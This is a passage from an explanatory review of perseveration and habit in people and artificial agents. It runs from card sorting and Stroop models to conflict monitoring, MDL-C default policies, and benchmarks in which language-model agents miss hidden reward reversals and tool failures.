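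This experiment showed how a goal can gain value by mistake, but it didn't test whether people keep pursuing a goal that is no longer rewarded. *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing this, with 85 people. Participants judged a field of moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, and a cue on each trial showed which rule to use. Correct answers were rewarded 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the others.

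After the rewards ended, people were still more accurate with the formerly rewarded rule, and about 1.7% faster. But Ballard and colleagues found no evidence that they had become worse at using the other rules. The cue told people which rule to use on every trial, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have chosen the old rule themselves. Reward can have a lasting effect on how well people carry out a goal, but there is little evidence that it makes them keep pursuing the goal.

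Balleine and Dezfouli object to calling this a habit. They argue that a habit usually aims at a movement, while the journalist aims at a change in the world, which is typical of goal-directed control. Whatever we call it, practising different movements won't correct this fault, because the agent will use the new movements to pursue the same goal.

Reaching a subgoal may also count as a success in itself. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) cites brain-imaging studies that found prediction errors (signals that a result was better or worse than expected) for subgoals as well as final goals. A separate signal for subgoals helps an agent learn the steps of a long task, but it could also keep rewarding the agent for reaching a subgoal that no longer matters.

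### Finding the level of the fault

The theory suggests three tests for an artificial agent, although they are inferences and not an established procedure. As with devaluation, the tester should run each test on a fresh copy of the trained agent.

In the first test, the tester interrupts a routine midway and makes the higher-level policy choose again. Suppose the tester interrupts the delivery robot just after it presses the broken button. If the robot then takes the corridor, its stored values were good enough and the fault was that the routine didn't stop. If it starts the same routine again, that routine's stored value is probably out of date.

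Many agents have no explicit options to interrupt, only a network that outputs one action after another. The tester can instead change the situation, for example by taking the part out of the robot's gripper just before the robot reaches the door. A robot running a fixed sequence will still press the button, drive through and open its empty gripper over the bench, while one that responds to its situation will go back for another part. The tester should use a working button, so that the missing part is the only change to respond to.

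The second test devalues a subgoal while the final goal keeps its value. Suppose the robot used to fetch a key card from a desk before each delivery, but the door no longer needs a card. The tester starts the robot at the door without a card so that it can learn about the change. If the robot still goes to the desk on its next delivery, the tester blocks its usual path there. A robot following a fixed sequence will run into the obstacle. If it finds another way to the desk, it is planning competently towards a goal that has become useless. For comparison, the tester should block the same path for a second copy of the robot whose door still needs the card.

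The third test is to find where errors begin. The tester counts only the first wrong action in each run, since one mistake can make the later steps wrong. If most runs go wrong at the start of a routine, the agent is probably choosing the wrong routine or subgoal. If they go wrong at the step that changed and the agent still finishes the routine, the routine is running without feedback. If the robot also presses the broken button on other jobs, it may have an outdated value for that action. An agent may make more mistakes at the start of a routine because it makes most of its choices there, so the tester also needs the pattern of errors from before the change.

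An agent could also fail these tests because it isn't good at the task. To check this, the tester can compare the agent's mistakes when the routine's next action is the best one with its mistakes when another action is better. An agent that lacks skill will make mistakes in both cases, while an agent stuck in a routine will make them mainly in the second. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison with 60 people who had learned sequences of actions, in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*.

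### Stopping a routine early

The most direct remedy for a routine that runs too long is to let the agent leave it. Sutton and colleagues proposed a rule for this. At each step, the agent compares Q(s, o), the value of continuing with option o in situation s, with V(s), the value of choosing afresh. It interrupts the option if

Q(s, o) < V(s)

An agent that follows this rule provably never does worse than one that always finishes its options, and it does better whenever there is some chance that it will interrupt one. In one example, an agent had to cross a space by travelling from landmark to landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark and 474 when it could turn towards the next one early. The shortest possible path took 425. The improvement required little extra computation because the agent had already worked out the values it needed.

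The proof assumes that these values are correct for the current environment, which is no longer true after a silent change. When the robot first finds the door shut, its stored value for continuing is still 10 and its value for the corridor is 6, so the rule doesn't interrupt the option. Interruption helps an agent that has good information but can't act on it until the option ends. If the information is old, the agent also has to learn while the option is running. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) notes that interruption only works with methods that learn this way, because the alternative needs options to run to completion.

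A stopping condition can also respond to an event without comparing values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists event-triggered stopping among the alternatives to a learned stopping probability. The robot could leave its routine whenever the door is still shut two seconds after a press. This would catch the broken button on the first run, but somebody has to specify what each step should achieve, or the agent has to learn to predict it. Sutton and colleagues also allow for time limits, which would get the robot with the stuck doorknob out of its routine. However, a time limit doesn't identify what went wrong, and it may cut off a routine that is merely slow.

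Agents can also learn when to stop a routine. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Option-Critic, which learns both the internal policies and the stopping conditions of options. But an agent trained only with doors that open has no reason to learn to stop when a door stays shut. Developers who want learned stopping conditions to handle failures therefore need to include some failures in training.

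Checking after every step gives up part of the benefit of routines. Balleine and Dezfouli note that chunking actions into routines saves an agent from evaluating every intermediate state, which matters more as a task gets more complex. An agent that can't check after every step could check only after the steps most likely to fail, or just before a step it can't undo.

Stopping a routine early does little to correct an outdated subgoal, because the agent will probably choose the same subgoal again. Ordinary experience may not correct it either. The robot that fetches a useless key card still completes every delivery, so the trip to the desk keeps its high stored value. The robot has to make some deliveries without the card to discover that the trip is unnecessary.

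## Checking whether an agent fails to notice a change or fails to override the old rule

A delivery robot that keeps pressing a broken button may have no internal sign that the button has stopped working, or it may have a sign that is too weak to override a practised response. The number of wasted presses can be the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. A sensor on the door would help the first robot. The second needs a change that gives the information it already has more influence over its actions.

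Psychologists call the capacity to let a current goal or instruction override a practised response *cognitive control*. Card sorting depends on it, and damage to the front of the brain impairs it. *Multiple Levels of Control Processes for Wisconsin Card Sorts* recounts Milner's finding that patients who had lost large parts of their frontal lobes to surgery perseverated much more than patients whose operations were further back. When the examiner stops accepting colour, a patient could fail to treat "wrong" as evidence against the colour rule, or could do so but then fail to keep the new rule strong enough to override the old one on every card.

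### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In a version of the card test for young children, a three-year-old first sorts pictures by colour. The experimenter then says the game has changed and asks the child to sort by shape. Many three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even if the experimenter repeats the new rule before every card. When asked where the rabbits go now, they point to the right tray, but they still put the next red rabbit with the red boats.

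These children's correct answers may not show that they have noticed the change and can't override the old rule, because the question is easier than the card. "Where do the rabbits go?" doesn't mention a colour, so it doesn't bring the old rule to mind, whereas the card is visibly red. When researchers made the question as hard as the card by asking where the *red* rabbits go, the gap between what children said and what they did disappeared. A child might also answer the easier question just by looking at the pictures on the trays.

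A correct answer therefore shows that the new rule is available to the agent in some form, but the rule may still be too weak to guide the agent's action when the old rule would lead to a different one.

### Two pathways and a task signal

The Stroop task, which dates from 1935, produces this kind of competition in adults. People see colour words in coloured ink and have to either name the ink colour or read the word. A conflicting word (GREEN in red ink) typically slows them by about 100 milliseconds when they name the ink colour, but the ink colour has almost no effect on their reading speed.

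Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, reproduced this pattern with a small neural network. It works as follows:

1. One pathway carries the ink colour and another carries the word. Each runs through its own intermediate units to a shared set of responses, "red" and "green".
2. Training presents words about ten times as often as colours, so the connections in the word pathway become stronger.
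3. A *task unit* represents the instruction. Switching on the unit for colour naming makes the colour pathway more responsive.
4. Evidence for each response builds up until one of them reaches a threshold.

An intermediate unit with total input x has an activity of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each of these units has a built-in input of −4, which keeps its activity near zero, and the task unit cancels this by adding 4 to the units for the current task. In the trained network, an ink colour adds 2.20 to its intermediate unit and a word adds 2.63 to its own. When the task is to name the ink, the colour unit's total input is 2.20, so its activity is 0.90. The word unit's total input is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37, so its activity is 0.20, which is enough to slow the answer but not to determine it.

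The same formula shows what happens if the task signal gets weaker.

| Strength of the colour-naming signal | Activity of the colour unit | Activity of the word unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With no signal, the word unit is more active than the colour unit and has stronger connections to the responses, so the network should read the word. Cohen and colleagues did weaken the signal, but they measured response times, not errors. Colour naming needed a stronger signal than word reading to reach the same speed, and an even stronger one when the word conflicted with the colour.

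In card sorting, the old colour rule corresponds to the word and the new form rule to the ink. If the task signal for form were weak, a subject who had the right instruction would still make a perseverative error. This network can't fail to notice a change, because its designers switch on the correct task unit for it. They deliberately left open how a person works out which task to do.

The model also implies that no rule is automatic in itself. In an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar, people learned to call shapes by colour names. After one day of practice, the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but the shapes had no effect on naming the ink colour. After 20 days, the shapes interfered strongly with naming the ink colour, and the ink colour had much less effect on naming the shapes. The model reproduced this reversal, but it showed too little interference halfway through, when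 people's two skills disrupted each other about equally. Practising a new rule could therefore stop an old rule from controlling behaviour without erasing the old rule.

### Measuring conflict between responses

The Stroop model does not explain how a brain can tell that it needs more control. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain monitors *conflict*, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. For two responses, their measure of conflict is proportional to the product of the activations. If the old response has an activation of 0.9 and the new one has 0, the product is 0. If the activations are 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.30.

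In an existing Stroop network, this measure of conflict was highest when the word and ink colour didn't match, and weakening the colour-naming signal raised it further. In line with this, brain scans showed that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, responded more to mismatches when they were rare and people were less focused on the ink.

In the second part of the theory, conflict on one trial adjusts control on the next:

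C(t + 1) = m × C(t) + (1 − m) × (a × E(t) + b)

Here C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, E(t) is the conflict on that trial, m determines how slowly control changes, and a and b are scaling constants. For example, with m = 0.8, a = 2 and b = 0, a trial with a conflict of 0.30 raises control from 0.20 to 0.28. A trial without conflict then lowers it to 0.22. With this loop, the simulations reproduced three known effects. People are less distracted just after a conflicting trial, less distracted when such trials are common, and slower and more accurate after an error.

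The simulations did not include card sorting, but the theory suggests that a weak task signal for form would leave both responses active and conflict high. If the link from conflict to control were also weak, the task signal would stay weak and the subject would keep making the same slips. If the subject had no idea that form was now the rule, nothing would compete with colour, so conflict would be close to zero and the subject would sort wrongly without hesitation. A conflict monitor can therefore detect a struggle to override the old rule, but it may miss a complete failure to notice the change.

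The loop can also strengthen the wrong task, because it increases control over whichever task the subject is currently trying to do. If the subject is still sorting by colour, more control makes them sort by colour more firmly. A separate process has to replace the task when the examiner rejects a match. O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues (2002) included such a process in their model of sorting-rule changes. In their simulated frontal cortex, success stabilises the current rule and failure destabilises it. The active rule then biases a separate system of learned associations. Weakening the response to failure should keep the old rule active, while weakening the bias should let old associations determine the response after the rule has changed. The model reproduced evidence that damage to two different frontal areas causes different impairments.

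Conflict can also be high when no rule is outdated. In another simulation by Botvinick and colleagues, a network completed a word from its first two letters. Conflict was high because many words fit, although none of them was an old habit. A tester who stops recording when the agent acts can miss most of the conflict. When Botvinick and colleagues' model of a visual attention task made an error, most of the conflict came after the response, as the correct answer kept gaining activation.

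### Keeping the new rule active

A three-year-old can state a rule and then break it. Conflict between responses explains when control should increase, but it doesn't explain this behaviour. Morton and Munakata (2002), in *Active versus latent representations*, explain it with two kinds of memory. *Active memory* is sustained activity that represents what matters now, such as the new rule. *Latent memory* is a bias left by earlier experience. In their neural networks, perseveration occurs when active memory of the new rule is too weak to overcome the latent bias towards the old one.

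Suppose a child's active memory supports the new shape rule with a strength of 0.4. A card showing a red rabbit activates the old colour rule with a strength of 0.6, so the child sorts it by colour. The question about rabbits activates the colour rule with a strength of only 0.1, so the child answers by shape. The same memory of the new rule is strong enough for the question but not for the card. Morton and Munakata use this idea to explain why children master one task earlier than another with the same formal structure, since the initial bias may be stronger in one of them.

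Some psychologists object that memory can't be the difficulty if the experimenter has just repeated the rule. They think children struggle to suppress the old response. The reply is that memory comes in degrees, so a child can remember a rule well enough to repeat it but not well enough to act on it. This reply would be untestable without an independent way to vary the strength of active memory.

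One way to check is to vary the delay between the change and the agent's response. In a classic task for infants, an adult hides a toy several times at place A, then hides it at place B in full view. After a short wait, the infant reaches for A. LibreTexts' *Development of PFC Active Memory Strength and the A not B Task* describes a model in which younger and older infants differ only in the strength of the connections that sustain activity in the prefrontal cortex. Stronger connections let the network retain the new location for longer.

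For illustration, suppose the memory of B starts at 1 and the bias towards A is 0.3. If the younger network keeps 70% of its activity at each time step, the memory falls to 0.34 after three steps and 0.24 after four, so the infant switches to the wrong place at the fourth step. If the older network keeps 90%, its memory stays above the bias for eleven steps. Both networks registered the toy's move, and an immediate test would find no difference between them.

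In card sorting, the theory allows two causes of the same perseverative error. The subject's active memory of "form" may be unusually weak, or the colour rule may be so well practised that a memory of normal strength can't override it. More errors after a longer delay would point to fading memory, and more errors after longer training on colour to a stronger bias.

How often people make perseverative errors also depends on the movement the error requires. Suppose a subject matches a red card to the red key card and hears "wrong". Sorting by colour again would repeat the failed response if the next card is red, but would mean choosing a different key card if it is blue. Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke (2023), in *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks*, found in three studies that people made fewer perseverative errors when the error would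 have repeated the failed response. They ruled out cognitive inhibition as the cause and favoured learning from reward. *Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance* reports the same pattern, which only models that combined model-based and model-free learning could reproduce.

Telling an agent that it was "wrong" can discourage a particular response without changing the rule behind it. The agent may then avoid the exact action that failed but apply the same rule to the next case. A tester can look for this by comparing errors that repeat the last action with errors that don't.

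### A default policy and a policy that overrides it

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an agent that develops habits and learns to override them. Their method, *minimum description length control* (MDL-C), is based on the principle that the best model of data minimises the length of its own description plus the length of a description of whatever it leaves unexplained. For example, "She drives to the office every day, except on the 14th" is a shorter account of a month than a list of every trip.

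In MDL-C, the data are the agent's own behaviour. The agent learns a policy π, which determines its actions, and a simpler default policy π₀, which summarises them. Training maximises

E[R] − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) measures how far the actual policy departs from it, and λ sets the weight of both penalties.

Two recurrent neural networks of the same size, given the same inputs, produce the two policies. The *control network* produces π, which always determines the action. It learns to earn reward while staying close to the default. The *default network* learns only to copy the control network. Noise in its connections limits how much detail it can store, so it keeps the most common behaviour and drops the exceptions. This is close to the view of habit as repetition, except that the default network copies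 all the action probabilities instead of only the actions taken.

After learning to reach one set of goals in a maze, an agent with the penalty on complexity found the shortest path to new goals sooner than an agent without it. But the default policy can also preserve old behaviour. When the rewards of two options drifted, the MDL-C agent tended to repeat its earlier choices, as rats do, and a version without the default network did not.

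In the navigation test, a cue told the agent which of two goals to reach. The cued goal was in the top left corner of the grid in 90% of training episodes and in the bottom right corner in the other 10%. After 30,000 episodes, the intact agent could reach the rare goal from any starting point. The researchers then disabled the control network and cued the rare goal again. The agent went to the frequent goal instead.

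The default network received the cue throughout. In a related maze task, the researchers measured which inputs the network used and found that it had learned to ignore the current goal. Information can reach an agent without affecting its choice, so a log showing only that a message arrived isn't enough to establish that the agent noticed it in any useful sense.

### Longer training and slower change

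Moskovitz and colleagues also tested how the length of training affects persistence. In the first phase, pressing a lever brought a reward of 1 half the time, and not pressing always brought 0.1. They varied the length of this phase from 100 to 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. In the next 750 trials, pressing brought nothing. In the omission version, not pressing brought 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability. In the version they call contingency degradation, it still brought 0.1.

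At the end of the second phase, they measured how likely the agent was to press. In the contingency-degradation results, longer initial training left the agent more likely to keep pressing, and disabling the default network weakened this effect. According to their methods, however, this version only stops the reward for pressing, so it differs from the test in which food arrives just as often without a press.

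A calculation shows how the default policy can hold the agent back. For a single choice with a fixed default policy, the policy that best balances reward against divergence is

π(a) proportional to π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/α)

where R(a) is the average reward for action a and α is the weight of the divergence penalty, which was 0.1 in these simulations. Pressing is now worth 0. Not pressing is worth 0.1 in the degradation version and an average of 0.6 in the omission version.

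| Probability of pressing under the default policy | Best probability of pressing, degradation | Best probability of pressing, omission |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 77% | 2% |
| 99% | 97% | 20% |

In the bottom row, even if the control network has learned exactly what each option is worth, it still presses 97% of the time in the degradation version. Stopping altogether would gain it 0.1 in reward but incur a penalty of 0.46, so its training objective favours continuing to press even though this loses reward. This agent has noticed the change but does not override the old rule. In the actual simulations, the default network also keeps learning, so it gradually copies any reduction in pressing and its influence weakens.

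A lower penalty would help an agent in this state, but better feedback wouldn't. In a separate task, the researchers had an agent choose between two items using several clues, and then cut the penalty's weight to a tenth. The control network began to use the clues more evenly, while the default network kept relying mostly on one.

### Divergence as a sign of an override

The difference between the two policies shows where the agent is overriding its default. Moskovitz and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that determined how quickly a change detector could raise an alarm:

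D = sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink and the task is to name the ink. The control network gives "red" a probability of 95% and "green" 5%, while the default network gives "red" 10% and "green" 90%. The divergence between them is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99. If the task is instead to read the word and the control network gives "green" 95%, the divergence is about 0.02. In the trained agent, divergence was highest when it had to name the ink of a conflicting word, and its response times followed a similar pattern.

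An artificial agent with two such networks could log this number at every step with little extra computation. A high value would mean that the choice depends on the control network and could revert to the old rule if that network fails. The choice can still be correct, as the answer "red" is in the example.

The dangerous cases have low divergence. An agent that hasn't noticed a change follows its default, so its divergence is near 0. The agent that knew about the change and still pressed 97% of the time has a divergence of about 0.01, which is too close to 0 to tell the two apart in practice. Average divergence may also be low because the agent avoids situations that require an override. When the MDL-C agent could choose between a set of Stroop trials with frequent conflict and a set with little, it preferred the set with little.

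A monitor would therefore need additional measurements. If rewards have fallen and divergence is still near zero, the agent is not overriding its old rule. The control network also estimates future reward. If that estimate has dropped, the network has detected the fall in reward, and the fault probably lies in the override. If it hasn't, the agent may not have noticed the change. Moskovitz and colleagues did not test their agent this way, and developers would first have to establish normal values for each task.

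Most agents have no separate default network. Their developers could instead save a copy of the agent from before the change and compare its action probabilities with those of the current agent on the same inputs. For a language-model agent with fixed weights, they could likewise compare the probabilities of its next action with and without the message announcing the change. A difference close to zero would show that the message has little or no influence on that choice, but it would not explain why.

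### Testing which failure has occurred

The simplest test is to tell the agent about the change. If its errors stop, it probably lacked evidence or hadn't understood the evidence it had. If it understands the message and the errors continue, more evidence is unlikely to help. A question that checks its understanding should include the features that trigger the old rule. For example, if the agent habitually uses a broken tool for certain files, "Which tool should you use for this file?" is a fairer test than "Which tools still work?"

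Moskovitz and colleagues cite a study of navigation after damage to the prefrontal cortex, in which unsuccessful trips often ended at a familiar place. Frequent reminders of the destination and rehearsing it aloud both improved performance, but a warning signal that carried no information about the destination did not. This suggests that the destination itself had to stay active, and that a general prompt to pay attention was not enough. A tester can run the same comparison on an artificial agent by giving one copy the new rule just before each choice and another copy only a message to be careful. Varying the delay between the reminder and the choice would then show whether the new rule loses influence over time. A software agent may also fail at other points between noticing a change and completing the task.

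A language-model agent might say that a tool is broken and then call it again. This resembles the behavior of the child with the red rabbit, but it doesn't show that the agent has a weak active memory or anything like a default network. The Stroop network has task units and MDL-C has two networks because their designers built them that way. In a language-model agent, the new rule and the record of old calls can be part of the same text. The agent may repeat a call because the record makes repetition more likely, or because it fails to use a sentence in the middle of a long context. It may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of people, as Schulz and Scheuber warn.

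Even in card sorting, models with quite different mechanisms can produce perseverative errors, so the error alone doesn't identify the mechanism in people. The behavioural tests still help researchers choose a repair, because they show which information changes what the agent does. To support a claim about mechanism, researchers would need to find a part inside the agent that carries the new rule, weaken it, and show that the old rule returns while the agent's other abilities stay intact.

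## Testing language-model agents with hidden reversals and tool failures

Researchers have adapted both reversal tests and card sorting for language-model agents, whose weights stay fixed throughout the test.

### Building a controlled test

In Ye's main test, an agent arranges meetings and can look up free times with any of 15 tools, divided into three groups of five. The tools all take the same inputs and return results in the same format, but only one group works at a time. A failed call returns a failure notice with no explanation. Ye's software checks messages and tool descriptions for words that might favour one group. It also varies the order in which the tools are listed between runs, so that position can't determine which group agents learn first.

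Neutral wording matters because descriptions have a large effect on how many groups of tools an agent calls. In a cloud-storage version with five groups, Ye described the same tools either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups on each turn when they were described as one service, but only about one when they were described as rivals.

The test also needs a matched run without a change. Ye saves the session just before a change and resumes it in three ways: a group that worked earlier works again, a group that has never worked starts to work, or nothing changes. The three branches share a history, so any difference between them comes from the change, apart from random variation.

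*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows why this comparison is necessary. The reward probabilities in that study never changed. When two options were equally likely to give a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses at strict sampling settings, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Staying did not lower their expected reward, because the other option was no better. An agent can therefore seem insensitive to losses without having an outdated rule.

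### Two planets with changing odds

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had three models choose between two planets, E and V, 250 times. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. The chances of winning on E and V were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The odds changed once the model had made at least 7 of its last 10 choices correctly, or after 16 trials at the latest. (When the planets were equal, the one that had been worse before counted as correct.)

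On the fixed schedule, the odds favoured E, then neither planet, then V, and then E again. On the random schedule, the task moved to either of the other two states with equal probability. Each model did 200 runs on each schedule. The prompt included all earlier choices and outcomes, with a warning that the better planet might change several times and that feedback could be misleading. The model had to answer with a single letter. Changing the letters or their order made little difference to the results.

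| Agent and schedule | Switched after a loss | Perseveration (trials) | Regret after a change (coins) | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
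| People | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

The first column of results shows the *lose-shift* rate, the share of losses after which the agent switches planets. All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins, but they switched after losses much less often than people did. The human data are not labelled with either schedule, so they are a rough reference rather than a matched control group.

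The rate at which people switch after a loss isn't necessarily the right target, either. Suppose an agent leaves a planet after two losses in a row, which is about right for outcomes this noisy. In the long run, it would switch after 17% of its losses on the better planet, 33% when the planets are equal and 44% on the worse planet. The rates for Gemini and GPT-5.2 are within this range, so they don't show rigidity by themselves, but DeepSeek's 4% is far below it.

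The same agent gives a benchmark for perseveration. After a direct swap, it would stay on the old planet for an average of

(1 + 0.8) / 0.8² ≈ 2.8 trials

The human figure is almost the same, and all the models' figures are more than twice as high. But the models' figures are hard to interpret because of how Wang and colleagues count perseveration.

### When a perseveration count includes correct choices

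Whenever the task enters a state in which one planet is better, Wang and colleagues count how many times in a row the agent chooses the planet that was better in the last such state. The count stops only when the agent chooses differently, even if the state ends first. No state lasts more than 16 trials, but DeepSeek's average counts are 19.6 and 27.4, so many of its counts must have continued into later states, where the old choice might be as good as the other or even better again.

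Under the random schedule, some correct choices also count as perseveration by the published definition. After a state that favours E, the task moves to the tie half the time, and from the tie it returns to the state favouring E half the time. So in a quarter of cases, the next state with a better planet favours the same planet as before, and an agent is correct to choose it again.

This could explain at least part of why all three models perseverated for longer on the random schedule, yet had less regret and won more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictability made the models more persistent. But the random schedule also contains periods in which persistence is correct, and these would raise the perseveration count and reduce regret.

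A better count would include only true reversals, stop when the state ends, and be accompanied by how often the agent reached the end without switching. Long counts have less effect on the time each agent took to choose the newly better planet. People typically chose it within one trial, while Gemini and GPT-5.2 took three to seven. The evidence that these two models adapted more slowly than people is therefore stronger than the perseveration averages alone would suggest.

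### How good reward can hide rigidity

On the random schedule, Gemini won almost as often as people and had less regret after changes, even though it perseverated longer. Some of its persistence did no harm, because the choice doesn't matter when the planets are equal, and staying is correct after an unlucky loss on the better planet. People may have lost some of the benefit of adapting quickly by leaving the better planet too readily.

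Total wins are also an insensitive measure of performance in this task, because choosing at random wins an average of 125 out of 250 trials, only 12 fewer than the human total.

DeepSeek's 84 wins on the fixed schedule are well below chance. The switching rule partly explains this, because a favourable state can end after seven trials if the agent chooses well, while an unfavourable one can last for 16 if it chooses badly. But under the published rules, an agent that never changed planets would win roughly 100 to 115 times, so a failure to switch can't fully explain DeepSeek's score, and some of its switches must have come at the wrong times.

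### What the fitted learning rates mean

Wang and colleagues also fitted a model-free learner to the choices. It updates its stored values as the rat did at the lever, except that a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and wins and losses can have different learning rates (η). The probability of choosing planet E is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (Q(E) − Q(V))))

where a high β makes the agent choose the planet with the higher value almost every time. To see what the estimates from the fixed schedule mean, suppose the favoured planet has a value of 0.6, the other has a value of 0, and the agent loses once.

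| Agent | η for losses | β | Chance of choosing the favourite before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 88% | 87% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.26 | 7.4 | 99% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 97% | 92% |
| People | 0.76 | 1.3 | 69% | 31% |

The DeepSeek learner barely changes its values after a loss. The Gemini learner lowers the favourite's value considerably, to 0.18, but still chooses the favourite most of the time because even a small difference in value has a large effect on its choice. Two agents can therefore both persist with a losing option for different reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest remedies for each, such as having the first kind of agent explain what a loss implies and making the second evaluate the other option on every trial.

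In a second version of the learner, each outcome also moves the value of the unchosen planet in the opposite direction. The estimated effect was about twice as large for Gemini and GPT-5.2 as for people. A win lowers the unchosen planet's value, so the agent has more to unlearn after a reversal. But a loss raises it, so the effect doesn't always make the agent more rigid.

These parameters describe patterns in the choices, not the mechanism inside the language model. A simple value learner can't represent the belief that the odds have swapped, so Wang and colleagues caution that a high learning rate may reflect an agent that detects changes. They also note that a tendency to repeat actions regardless of their value could raise the estimate of β. These fits therefore don't solve the old problem of separating stored values from repetition.

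Sampling settings can also change the lose-shift rate. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*, when the options had unequal rewards, Gemini 2.5 switched after 1% of losses at the strict settings and 51% at the most random ones. The 51% rate is close to the human rate in the planet task, but at those settings the model also switched after 32% of wins, so the added randomness made it less persistent without making it better at using losses.

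### Inferring a reversal from one error

*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task with fully reliable feedback, where a single failure is reason enough to switch. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. A lose-shift rate of 50% would suggest rigidity in that task.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) tests whether an agent with reliable feedback can infer from one error that other answers have changed too. People and models learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of four nonsense words. From time to time, all four correct answers reversed without warning. An agent that relearns each answer separately has to make an error on each word, while one that infers the reversal can answer the other three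 correctly after its first error.

In some sessions, models inferred the reversal. Their accuracy rose from almost zero on the first trial after the change to about 80% on the second, compared with over 90% in people. In other sessions, they recovered gradually. Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by accuracy on that second trial, so the sharp recovery in the first group is partly a result of the sorting. The share of sessions in which they inferred the reversal is more informative. It was lower in models than in people, and among open-weight models it rose with size.

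### Tools that stop working

Ye's tool test also has reliable failures, but the agent can call several tools on each turn. In the main version, group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40 and again after turn 65, the session branches into the three possibilities described above. There are 16 runs for each model.

Ye's main score, *set-shifting accuracy*, starts from the share of lookup calls that go to the working group after each change. Multiplying these shares gives the score for the whole run. If an agent always calls one tool from the working group and one from another, its share is 0.5, and after three changes its score is

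0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

This agent would still find a meeting time on every turn. Ye therefore measures *completion* separately, as the share of turns on which the agent uses at least one working lookup tool, uses every required supporting tool, and takes no forbidden action. The *single-routine rate* is the share of post-change periods in which an agent uses the same combination of groups on every turn that includes a lookup.

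| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with a prompt to switch | Completion after a change to group C | Single-routine rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 87% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 66% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 60% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 39% | 66% |

The completion and single-routine figures are for the ordinary prompt. GPT-5.5 has one of the lowest accuracy scores but the highest completion rate because it kept calling the working group along with others. A failure to adapt explains little of its low accuracy, since it scored 0.28 when group B kept working after turn 40 and 0.27 when group A took over again. Its score fell to 0.14 when the change was to group C, which had never worked before, but GPT-5.5 still completed most turns. Its extra calls take time and may run into usage limits, but they protect it when a tool fails.

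DeepSeek's results look more like those of an agent following an outdated rule. It scored 0.82 when B kept working, but only 0.41 when A took over and 0.38 when C did. In one run it settled on A at the start and never moved to B or C. At turn 41, when asked for a morning meeting, it tried two tools from group A, concluded that everything had failed, and proposed an afternoon time supplied by a supporting tool. It made the same two kinds of lookup call on the following turns.

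That run doesn't count as perseveration with B, because the agent had never settled on B. Ye counted an agent as settled on B if at least 80% of its lookup calls went to B just before the change to C. DeepSeek met this criterion in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. In those runs, when the models missed the working group after the change, DeepSeek returned to B in 100% of cases and Gemini in 93%. MiMo met the criterion in only two runs, so its main problem was failing to settle on the working group before the change.

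### Why the prompt helped some models more than others

The prompt told agents to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups on one turn. Mixing groups had caused GPT-5.5's low accuracy, so much of the rise in its accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 may reflect fewer extra calls rather than better detection of changes. But it also stopped missing the working group after a change to C, which it had previously done on 18% of turns.

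DeepSeek's improvement is better evidence that a prompt can correct persistence. After a change to C, it missed the working group on 36% of turns without the prompt and on none with it. In one run it tried B, then A, then C in a single turn, and used only C after that. MiMo missed the working group more often with the prompt, at a rate of 44% compared with 34% without it, so it evidently needed more than an instruction. Ye tested the prompt on only eight runs per model.

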